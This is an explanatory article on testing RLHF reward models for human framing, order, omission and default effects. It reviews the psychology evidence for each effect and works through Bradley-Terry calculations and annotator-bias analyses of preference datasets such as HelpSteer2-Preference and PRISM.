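# Testing Reward Models with Framing, Order and Default Effects from Moral Psychology

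## What reward models learn from, and why human inconsistency matters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that should predict how much people would prefer that response. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because paying people to grade every reply a language model produces during training would cost too much. A reward model that has learned from a large set of human choices can grade them all. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Some of the human choices concern moral advice, and psychologists have found that people's moral judgements change with the wording of a question, the order of the cases and what happens if nobody acts. A reward model may learn these effects along with the judgements. One way to find out is to run the psychologists'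 experiments on the model.

### From one comparison to a chatbot

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father, who has dementia, asks every morning where his wife is. His wife died two years ago, and the daughter wants to know what to tell him. A language model produces two replies. One advises her to break the news gently each time, and the other advises her to change the subject. An annotator, usually a contractor with written instructions, marks the second as better. The prompt, the two replies and the annotator's choice make up one row of a preference dataset.

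*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of what happens next. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the dataset contained many more comparisons than its 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number. In the last stage, the language model that would become the chatbot, called the policy, wrote replies to 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that high-scoring replies became more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited how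 far the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. No human graded the replies in this last stage, so the contractors' rankings shaped replies they never read.

Training has since grown more elaborate. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes recipes with many rounds, in which a large share of the work now goes to problems whose answers a program can check. No program can check moral advice in this way, so models learn it in the stages that train on preferences. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that this captures equivalent preferences from the same data, so the policy still learns whatever is in the annotators' judgments. They also argue that reward models, which developers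 usually treat as disposable, deserve study in their own right because they encode human values more directly than the finished chatbot does.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models learn through a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′ given x) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two responses, and r is the score. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. The margin is the difference between the two scores.

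Suppose the reward model gives 1.4 to the reply that steers the conversation elsewhere and 0.4 to the reply that breaks the news. The margin is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose the steering reply. A margin of 0 predicts an even split, and a margin of 3 predicts 95 in 100.

Training runs this calculation in reverse. For each row of the dataset, the algorithm computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. With a margin of 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the steering reply and 1.31 if she chose the other. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. If 73 in 100 annotators choose the steering reply, the average loss is lowest at a margin of almost exactly 1.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep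 learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Adding 10 to the scores of both responses in a comparison leaves the margin between them, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison share the same prompt. A score of 1.4 for a reply to one prompt and 0.2 for a reply to another therefore does not mean the first reply is preferred. Similarly, if rewording a prompt lowers both scores, this is evidence of a changed preference only if the margin also changes.

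### Random noise and systematic shifts

The formula assumes that people choose according to a stable preference, with some random error. In Lambert's statement of it, each item has a hidden strength, and the choices we observe are a noisy reflection of those strengths. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the annotator assigns each response a reward, a random amount is added to each reward, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is the sigmoid formula.

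Random inconsistency alone does little damage. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, and a reward model can still learn from such data. If one annotator in ten clicked at random on the dementia question, the share choosing the steering reply would fall from 73% to 71%, and the fitted margin from 1.0 to 0.89. The model would still score the more popular reply higher, and adding annotators would make that result more reliable.

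If the prompt instead asks whether the daughter should "hide the death from him", and this phrase lowers the appeal of the steering reply by 1.5 for every annotator, the margin becomes −0.5 and the share drops to 38%. Asking a million more people would only make the estimate of that 38% more precise. Because the phrase is part of the reward model's input, the network can learn to lower the steering reply's score when it sees such phrasing, including in prompts no annotator has seen.

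An annotator's preference for whichever reply appears first on the screen has a different effect, because an ordinary reward model doesn't receive screen position as input. If the interface shuffles the replies, each benefits half the time. A push of 0.5 towards the top reply would give shares of 82% and 62% in the two orders, an average of 72%, and a fitted margin of 0.94. Shuffling therefore turns the position bias into noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording, which is the same in both orders.

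Assuming that people choose more noisily cannot account for the wording effect. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, explain that the standard formula multiplies the margin by a rationality parameter, β. When β is zero, both replies are equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows, people pick the one with the higher reward more reliably. A fixed β treats every departure from the true preference as uniform noise. Lowering it moves the predicted split closer to even, but for any β above zero a positive margin still predicts a majority for the same reply, so no setting turns a true margin of 1.0 into the 38% in the example. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) similarly reports that, in simulation, fitting β to artificial people with systematic biases was useful but could not always reproduce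 their behaviour.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and loss aversion, and had an algorithm infer from their actions what they wanted. When the algorithm treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the evidence and kept its initial guess. When it had the right model of the bias, it could learn more about the person's goals than it would from a perfectly rational person. This was true at some strength of every bias but one. These were small artificial worlds, and the algorithm watched sequences of actions rather than choices between texts, so the harm from using the wrong model may be larger or smaller for chatbots.

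Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that real annotators fit the assumption reasonably well when one response is plainly better, but doubt that they do on contested questions of value. In one dataset of harm ratings, they found that less consistent annotators also rated content as less harmful, which is a systematic difference rather than random noise.

### The effects in question

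A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts and options in different words. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain programme. Kahneman and Tversky told another group that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and most of that group chose the gamble.

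Order effects come in two forms. In a position effect, an option's place in a list or pair changes how likely people are to choose it. For example, an annotator comparing the replies "report her" and "talk to her" about a colleague's petty theft might pick whichever comes first. In a carry-over effect, judging one case changes the judgement of the next. Someone who has just condemned a surgeon for killing one patient to save five may also condemn a driver who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid five, but might have excused the driver if his case had come first.

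A default effect is a tendency to favour the option that applies if people do nothing. For example, a man might stay on the organ donor register when the state enrols everyone, even though he would never have signed up himself.

Omission bias is close to this but concerns whether a person acts. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) includes a story in which a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing. In another the opponent orders it unprompted and the player keeps quiet, though a warning would have stopped him. The intention and the illness are the same in both, yet across such stories subjects often rated the harmful omission as less immoral. To establish the bias, a tester has to swap the outcomes of acting and not acting. Suppose a flood will reach the east village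 unless a sluice keeper diverts it to the west one. A person who would leave the sluice alone, and would still do so if the villages changed places, is favouring inaction rather than either village.

Doing nothing usually leaves the default in place, so omission bias is easy to confuse with a preference for the default. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov separated the two by varying the value of the status quo independently of whether the better outcome followed from an act or an omission. Yes-no bias, a tendency to favour the word "yes" or "no" regardless of what the answer commits one to, can also confuse the results. If every question asks whether the keeper should open the sluice, a habit of answering "no" looks exactly like omission bias.

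### Testing without an answer key

A framing test can be used even though nobody can say for certain whether the sure programme or the gamble is the right response to the disease. It relies only on invariance, the requirement that a judgement stay the same when nothing but morally irrelevant features of the presentation change. In Kahneman and Tversky's formulation, two versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together should produce the same preference when they see them separately.

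To apply this to a reward model, the tester writes a matched pair, two versions of one item that differ only in the feature under test. The tester scores the same two replies under each wording, one recommending the sure programme and one recommending the gamble, and subtracts the second score from the first. Suppose this margin is +0.8 when the prompt counts the people saved and −0.6 when it counts the people who die. The framing effect is the difference between the margins, 1.4. The right programme is the same under both wordings, so the model ranks the replies wrongly under at least one of them. The subject of the dilemma and the general appeal of each recommendation cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions.

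A reward model that always gave the crueller reply the higher score would pass every invariance test, so a model can pass and still have terrible values. The method also depends on agreement that the feature being varied is irrelevant. That agreement is close to universal for the disease problem. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents wanted to give consistent answers once they saw both versions, even while they still felt drawn to a different answer in each. There is no such agreement about acts and omissions. Spranca and colleagues held that the distinction makes no moral difference when intentions and outcomes match, but they cited philosophers on both sides. Auditors may therefore disagree about whether a shift in scores is a failure of invariance or sound moral judgement.

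### Three kinds of model under one name

Researchers use the term "reward model" for systems that work in different ways, and which effects a test can detect depends on the system.

The reward model that Ouyang and colleagues trained scores one response at a time, a type that the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls pointwise. The input doesn't include the rival response, so the order of the two cannot affect their scores. Each score is also computed separately, so a carry-over effect can appear only if the tester puts the earlier case into the prompt.

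A pairwise model takes two responses and outputs the better one. One response has to come first in the input, so a position effect is possible. The model doesn't score each response separately, so the tester has to use its choices, or the probability of each choice if the model provides it.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives its task in words and writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists three ways of using one: to rate a single response on a scale, to pick between two, or to rank a list. The wording of the judge's instructions can also bias the result. A well-known set that Lambert reprints tells the judge to avoid position biases and ignore the length of the responses, because a designer cannot build the judge to do so. Some developers train a language model specifically to write such verdicts. *RightDiff* (2026)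 counts these as a separate family, generative reward models, and keeps "LLM-as-a-judge" for general-purpose models without that training.

Results from one kind of reward model may not transfer to another. *RRC* (2026) trained a generative reward model and a conventional scoring model from the same small Llama model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but using its output as the score in reinforcement learning brought only a marginal gain. A laboratory could reasonably use the generative model to sort responses and the conventional one to train its policy, and an audit of the generative model would then not cover the one used in training.

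Three questions remain open. Do reward models inherit these effects from people, or do the shifts disappear between annotation and scoring? Do experiments that psychologists designed for people, who tire and remember the previous question, measure anything useful in a network that does neither? When a test does find a shift, is it a fault to correct or an accurate picture of how people judge?

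## Which human effects are reliable enough to test for

In the disease example, the reward model's margin moved by 1.4 when the prompt counted deaths instead of survivors. To interpret that number, an auditor needs to know how much the same change shifts people's judgments, and in which direction. Psychologists have measured some of these shifts repeatedly, in thousands of people. Others have been found only in a single small sample, or change direction from one story to the next. If an effect hasn't been established in people, an auditor can't use it to compare the model with them.

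### Lives saved and lives lost

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the original figures for the disease problem, from short questionnaires given to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. Of the 152 students who read the version that counts lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of the 155 who read the version that counts deaths.

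The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into margins. A 72% share corresponds to a margin of 0.94 in favour of the certain programme, and a 22% share to a margin of −1.27. A reward model that matched the students' choices exactly would shift by about 2.2 between the two wordings, so a shift of 1.4 would be smaller than the students' shift.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer a certain 200 to a one-in-three chance of 600. Similarly, 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer to gamble when the options are described as deaths. The theory predicts the direction of the effect, which an auditor can write down before running the test.

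The effect has held up in much larger samples, even among philosophers. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a disease threatening 800 people or a nuclear meltdown threatening 600. In the first story they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. As margins, the shifts are about 2.1 and 1.9. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not measurably reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less susceptible.

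*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, gives a lower figure. When separate groups read the two wordings, the average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.50, meaning the groups differed by half a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

That average is probably too high, because journals tend to publish small studies only when they find an effect. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak effects, and a suspicious cluster of results that only just reached statistical significance. They corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results looks symmetrical. The correction added 93 results and lowered the average to 0.22.

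Multiplying d by 1.81 roughly converts it to a margin, so these averages correspond to shifts of 0.9 and 0.4. If opinion is evenly split on average, a shift of 0.9 moves the share choosing an option from 39% to 61%, and a shift of 0.4 moves it from 45% to 55%.

The corrected figure is probably too low for the disease problem. The study of philosophers and other academics found an effect of about one standard deviation in 1,378 first responses, which is too large a sample for the effect to be a small-sample fluke. Effects also vary widely between experiments. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies that the true effect in a comparable new experiment could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1. If a reward model's scores barely shift on one new story, people's responses to that story may therefore barely shift too.

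The pool also covers a narrower range of stories than its size suggests. Of its 243 distinct results from experiments with separate groups, 207 used the disease problem or a variation with different numbers or another catastrophe. The average effect was 0.53 for the variations and 0.54 for the original. An auditor can therefore change the disaster and the numbers with some confidence that the effect will hold, which is useful because the original probably appears many times in a language model's training text. The average for everything except the original was 0.46, so the few scenarios of other kinds must have produced weaker effects. A framing test about honesty or fair pay would have much less human evidence behind it.

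The two wordings also may not mean the same thing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite an argument by the psychologist David Mandel that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose differently. Writing "exactly 200" and "exactly 400" removes the ambiguity, but most of the human figures come from wordings without "exactly", so an auditor who adds it should collect new human answers.

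### "Saving five" or "killing one"

Many experiments on moral judgement use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People usually approve of diverting the trolley more readily than of pushing the man, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five.

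Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half read a version that spoke of killing and half a version that spoke of saving, with identical outcomes. People agreed more readily with diverting the trolley when the text described it as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one, as the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2014) recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

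*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports an online experiment that tested this wording alongside four other effects, using moral philosophers and laypeople. The plan for the experiment was publicly registered in advance. In one story, a man named Carl sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can draw it away by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise. Half saw a version that ended by mentioning that the five swimmers would be saved, and the other half saw one that ended by mentioning that the fisherman would be killed.

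The change of ending significantly shifted the laypeople's ratings but not the philosophers'. Of the five effects, the disease-type framing was the largest and the only one individually significant among philosophers. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects at once, though he expected it to replicate.

The two versions of the shark story also differ more than those of the disease problem. "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome, while "the swimmers being saved" and "the fisherman being killed" describe different parts of it. Everyone had already read about both parts, so the wording changed the emphasis but not the information they had. One commenter on the study suggested that "killed" might make people think of an intention to kill, which could matter morally. Horvath replied that nothing in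 the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead.

The same experiment gives a reason to leave out of an audit the effect of saying "you" in a story instead of naming someone else. Earlier work had suggested that this changes how people judge an action. In one dilemma, a traveller could save a group of captives by shooting one of them. According to figures that Demaree-Cotton tabulates from Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 19% of laypeople said the traveller had to shoot when he was "you", compared with 53% when he was "Jim". Philosophers shifted in the opposite direction, from 36% for "you" to 9% for "Jim". Horvath and Wiegmann had enough participants to detect a modest effect and concluded that it probably doesn't exist in either group. Demaree-Cotton also doubts that the versions are equivalent, because readers know more about their own feelings and abilities than about Jim's.

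Auditors can also ignore the once-popular idea that almost any subtle cue will change people's judgements. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on priming, in which an incidental cue is supposed to influence a later judgement, has had spectacular replication failures, while research on framing still looks solid.

### How many people change their minds

Demaree-Cotton uses the difference between two groups to estimate how many individuals would change their answer, since the difference doesn't show this directly. If 90% of one group call an action right and 20% of another group call it right under a different wording, she infers that the wording decides the answer for 70% of people. Across published experiments on wording and order, she estimated that an average of 80% of people would have given the same judgement either way, with estimates for individual experiments ranging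 from 60% to 96%.

McDonald and colleagues object that this treats a difference between groups as a fact about individuals. People can switch in both directions, and those switches partly cancel out in the group percentages. The 50-point gap in the disease problem shows that at least 50% of people would switch programmes. But the same percentages are compatible with up to 94% switching, if 72% switched from the certain programme to the gamble and 22% switched the other way. The average of 80% who would not change is therefore an upper limit.

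Only experiments that show both versions to the same people can narrow this range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against relying on some moral judgements. But the first version can influence the answer to the second. Choices moved closer to an even split when Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed people a second disaster with the opposite wording.

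With a reward model that scores one response at a time, an auditor can avoid this problem, test both versions of every item and count the reversals directly. The average shift in margin is better for comparing the model with people, because it has an exact counterpart in human experiments with separate groups and the reversal count does not.

The size of an effect may also depend on what people are asked. Demaree-Cotton left the disease problem out of her survey because it asks which programme people favour, not which is morally right, and she suspects that questions about choices produce larger effects. A reward model test based on "Is it wrong to…?" should use human figures from questions about wrongness.

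### How one case changes the next

Carry-over effects are well established but uneven. In *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem*, Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello gave 62 Italian law students the switch and footbridge cases in one order or the other. Diverting the trolley was acceptable to 94% of those who read the switch case first, compared with 78% of those who read the footbridge case first. The share who accepted pushing the man hardly changed with order, at 46% and 48%.

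This is weak evidence on its own. The percentages represent 33 of 35 students and 21 of 27, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed the same pattern in several earlier experiments, including Petrinovich and O'Neill's. Approval of the switch case fell when it followed a case that people condemned, while approval of the condemned case did not change.

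In one experiment, 50 people each judged five trolley cases in a row. Half began with the footbridge case and moved through three intermediate cases to the switch case. The other half judged them in reverse order. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 4.08 when the switch case came first and 2.68 when it came last, a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. Average agreement with pushing the man in the footbridge case was 2.16 in both orders. Of the 20 people who began by opposing the push, 17 also opposed intervening in the switch case.

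Such small groups give only rough estimates. In a pilot study, 15% of the 20 people who saw only the switch case disagreed with diverting the trolley. In the main experiment, 32% of the 25 people who saw it first disagreed. Neither group had read another case beforehand, so the difference is probably mostly due to chance.

Larger samples confirm that order affects moral judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that philosophers' judgements shifted with order about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* that 54% of philosophers gave both cases in a trolley pair the same rating when they saw them in one order, compared with 73% in the other.

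In their later study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited from different philosophy departments and asked participants to rate each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the trolley scored 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Pushing, in the footbridge case, scored 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, an effect of 0.18. So order does affect ratings of the footbridge case, but so little that an experiment with 25 people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect it.

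Nobody has settled why the two cases differ. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel they must justify a prohibition. Someone who condemns the push may adopt a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to the switch. People who approve of the switch feel no need for a rule, so they have none to apply to the push. Lanteri and colleagues suggest that pushing someone provokes a strong emotion, which affects later reasoning and is hard to change by reasoning.

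An auditor can learn more from the uneven pattern than from a single shift. If a reward model has learned the pattern from people, adding the footbridge case to the prompt should clearly lower the margin of a reply that recommends diverting the trolley, but adding the switch case should barely change the margin of a reply that recommends pushing. A model that scores both recommendations lower after any grim story would lower both margins. People in these experiments gave a verdict on the first case before they read the second, so a prompt that describes the first case without a verdict does not closely replicate the experiment.

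The evidence that order changes people's general principles is much weaker. In the 2012 study, order affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Support was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In the later study it was 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Likewise, Lanteri and colleagues found that about 74% of their students saw a moral difference between killing and letting die, whichever case they had read first. An auditor looking for carry-over should therefore test judgements about cases, not abstract principles.

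### Acts, omissions and defaults

Some experiments on omissions measure how harshly people judge someone who causes harm compared with someone who allows it, while others test whether people would themselves choose to do nothing.

There is good evidence that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. In 2020, Jamison, Yay and Feldman published a preregistered replication of one of Spranca, Minsk and Baron's experiments, with 313 participants. Each participant read about either the act or the omission, so nobody could compare the two. Those who read about the act still judged it more immoral, by about 0.45 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman also found a moderate average effect, with large differences between studies.

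Order can change the size of this effect, and the direction of the change is unpredictable. Demaree-Cotton reports an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which 80% of people rated an act worse than an omission if they judged the omission first, but only 50% did if they judged the act first. The 2012 study of philosophers included a pair of stories in which someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer one. Of the philosophers who judged the act first, 38% rated the two as equally bad or good, compared with 25% of those who judged the omission first. For a similar pair of stories about oxygen, the order effect was reversed, with figures of 17% and 29%. An auditor who wants to measure how a reward model treats acts and omissions should put them in separate prompts.

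The evidence that people prefer to do nothing is more contested. In 1990, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could kill some of them. Many refused the vaccine even when it would cause fewer deaths than the disease. Lanteri and colleagues describe a similar real case from the 1970s, when British and Japanese health authorities suspended a childhood vaccine because it might cause deaths, although it prevented more than it risked causing. But in a 2003 study by Connolly and Reb, most participants chose to vaccinate when the two risks were equal. Connolly and Reb argued that earlier ways of asking had exaggerated the reluctance.

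The vaccine question also lacks the swapped version that a test for omission bias needs. Acting always means vaccinating, so a dislike of vaccines would produce the same answers as omission bias.

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and having to decide whether to be donors. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. The gap between the two defaults corresponds to a shift in margin of about 1.8.

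In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, small changes to the way choices are presented, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction for publication bias and found an average of 0.04. Neither average isolates the effect of defaults, because both also include reminders, labels and other nudges.

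Default effects also fit reward models poorly. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they read it as a recommendation. Effort doesn't apply to a reward model, so only the second explanation could carry over directly. And the participants were choosing for themselves, whereas a reward model scores advice to someone else.

### Choosing effects for an audit

The margins in this table are for a hypothetical reward model whose scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula and match people's choices exactly. Margins converted from ratings are rougher than those converted from percentages.

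| Effect | Size in people | Expected direction | Strength of evidence | Are the two versions equivalent? | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lives lost | 72% against 22% in the original, a margin shift of 2.2; average across studies 0.9, or 0.4 after correction | The certain option gains when the text counts survivors | Strong for the disease problem and close variations | Nearly; "200" may mean "at least 200" | Yes, as the main framing test, with new stories and numbers |
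| "Save" or "kill" in a sacrifice dilemma | No dependable single figure | Acting gains when the text mentions saving | Moderate, and clearer in laypeople than in philosophers | Same facts, different emphasis | Yes, as a secondary test |
| Switch case after footbridge case | d = 0.62, a margin shift of about 1.1 | Diverting the trolley looks worse | Strong | The case is identical and only the preceding text differs | Yes, with the earlier case and a verdict in the prompt |
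| Footbridge case after switch case | d = 0.18, about 0.3 | Pushing looks slightly less bad | Moderate; only large samples can detect it | As above | Yes, for comparison with the row above |
| "You" or a named person | Inconsistent | Opposite in different groups | Weak | Doubtful | No |
| Harsher judgement of acts than omissions | d of about 0.45, or 0.8 | The act looks worse | Good | Disputed, because the difference may matter morally | Yes, but report it separately from framing |
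| Preference for doing nothing | Depends on how the researcher asks | Inaction gains | Contested | Only if a second version swaps the outcomes | Only with swapped outcomes |
| Default option | 42% against 82%, about 1.8 | The default gains | Good for organ donation, disputed for nudges in general | The options are the same, but a default may imply advice | As an exploratory test, with new human answers |

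## Checking the preference data for annotators' inconsistencies

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a dilemma, whereas an annotator compares two replies about a dilemma, often under written guidelines and in the middle of a long session. Her biases matter for a reward model only if they change the labels in a way the model can connect with the text of the prompt or the replies, its only inputs.

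### Which effects can reach the labels

Framing effects have the easiest route, because the words that sway the annotator are usually in the prompt, which the reward model also reads.

The wording of the annotators' guidelines is more troublesome. Asking which reply is "less harmful" may produce different choices from asking which is "more helpful to someone in distress", and this would affect every label in the dataset. The reward model is not given the guidelines, so it learns the shifted choices as ordinary preferences. Rewording the prompts in a later test of the model will not reveal the shift, because it is the same for every prompt wording, so it has to be caught during labelling.

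Annotators who prefer inaction may favour replies that advise leaving things alone, and the reward model can then learn to score such advice higher.

Position effects, carry-over effects and defaults in the annotation software leave no trace in the text. An ordinary reward model can therefore learn them only when they correlate with something in the text, for example when one language model's replies always appear first.

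### Random order, fixed order and shared wording

Suppose an annotator's true preference for reply y over reply y′ corresponds to a margin of d, and whichever reply she sees first gains a bonus of b. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she chooses y with probability sigmoid(d + b) when y comes first and sigmoid(d − b) when it comes second. If the software picks the order at random, the probability that the label favours y is the average of the two:

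P(y chosen) = ½ [sigmoid(d + b) + sigmoid(d − b)]

With d = 1 and b = 0.5, as in the earlier dementia example, this gives 0.720 instead of 0.731. Some algebra turns the average into the margin that a reward model would learn from such labels:

fitted margin = ln [(e^d + cosh b) / (e^(−d) + cosh b)], where cosh b = (e^b + e^(−b)) / 2

If b is zero, cosh b is 1 and the fitted margin is exactly d. If d is zero, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the fitted margin is zero, so random order never creates a preference between two equally good replies. If d is positive, the top is larger than the bottom, so the fitted margin still favours the better reply however large the bonus is. A bigger bonus adds the same amount to the top and bottom, which moves the ratio towards 1 and the margin towards zero. For example, a bonus of 2 reduces a true margin of 1 to 0.45.

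The bonus cancels out across the dataset. A pair with a single label was judged in only one order, so its label includes the full bonus. The reward model recovers the right ranking only because it learns from many similar pairs, and the bonus went the other way in half of them.

A fixed order shifts the labels in one direction. If y always comes first, the fitted margin is d + b. With d = −0.3 and b = 0.5, a reply that people like slightly less than its rival ends up ahead by 0.2. Whether the reward model's error carries over to new prompts depends on what determined the order. If the order was arbitrary, the errors favour one kind of reply on some prompts and another kind on others, so they mostly cancel. If the newer of two language models always supplied the first reply, the reward model can learn to overrate the newer model's style.

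Wording that every annotator sees affects the fitted margin in the same way as a fixed order. If the wording changes the appeal of y by w, the fitted margin is d + w.

Experimental evidence indicates that shared conditions can shift labels in this way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changes to the interface and to annotators' training systematically altered the preferences people expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. The participants compared sequences of actions, so the shifts may differ in size for moral advice.

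### The five-point gap in HelpSteer2-Preference

Few teams publish how often annotators chose the response in each position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports this for a dataset that Nvidia used to train reward models. Three to five annotators compared two numbered responses to each prompt and rated one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Their averaged ratings favored Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points.

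Most of the difference, 3.7 points, came from pairs in which annotators rated one response only slightly better. A weak position effect would produce that pattern, because it would change only close comparisons. So would a small difference in quality, and Wang and colleagues note that stronger language models may have supplied Response 2 more often. The annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for Response 1. These ratings suggest a difference in quality, but position could have influenced them too, because the annotators could see both responses while rating. The published figures can't separate the two explanations, but showing annotators the same pairs in the opposite order would.

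Even if position explains the whole gap, the effect is small. Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks that weren't tied, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.13. If the responses are shown in random order, a bonus of that size would reduce a margin of 1 to 0.996.

The team's data cleaning matters more to an auditor. For each task, they kept the three most similar annotations. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart, and the 22% where the average was zero. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 to 0.878. This filtering removes careless annotators and idiosyncratic opinions, but it can't remove a bias that all the annotators share, because a shared bias makes them agree. It also discards many of the close comparisons in which a position effect would be easiest to see.

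### The same person, asked twice

Testing whether a person's answers are stable requires them to judge the same thing more than once, but most preference datasets contain no such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow a partial check: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. Someone with a genuine preference gives much the same answer on another day or to another wording. Someone with a constructed preference works out an answer on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a new wording can change it. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as when an annotator misreads the scale. They recommend excluding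 or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, and repairing the task or screening annotators where there are artifacts.

Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, which could be seen as balanced or evasive.

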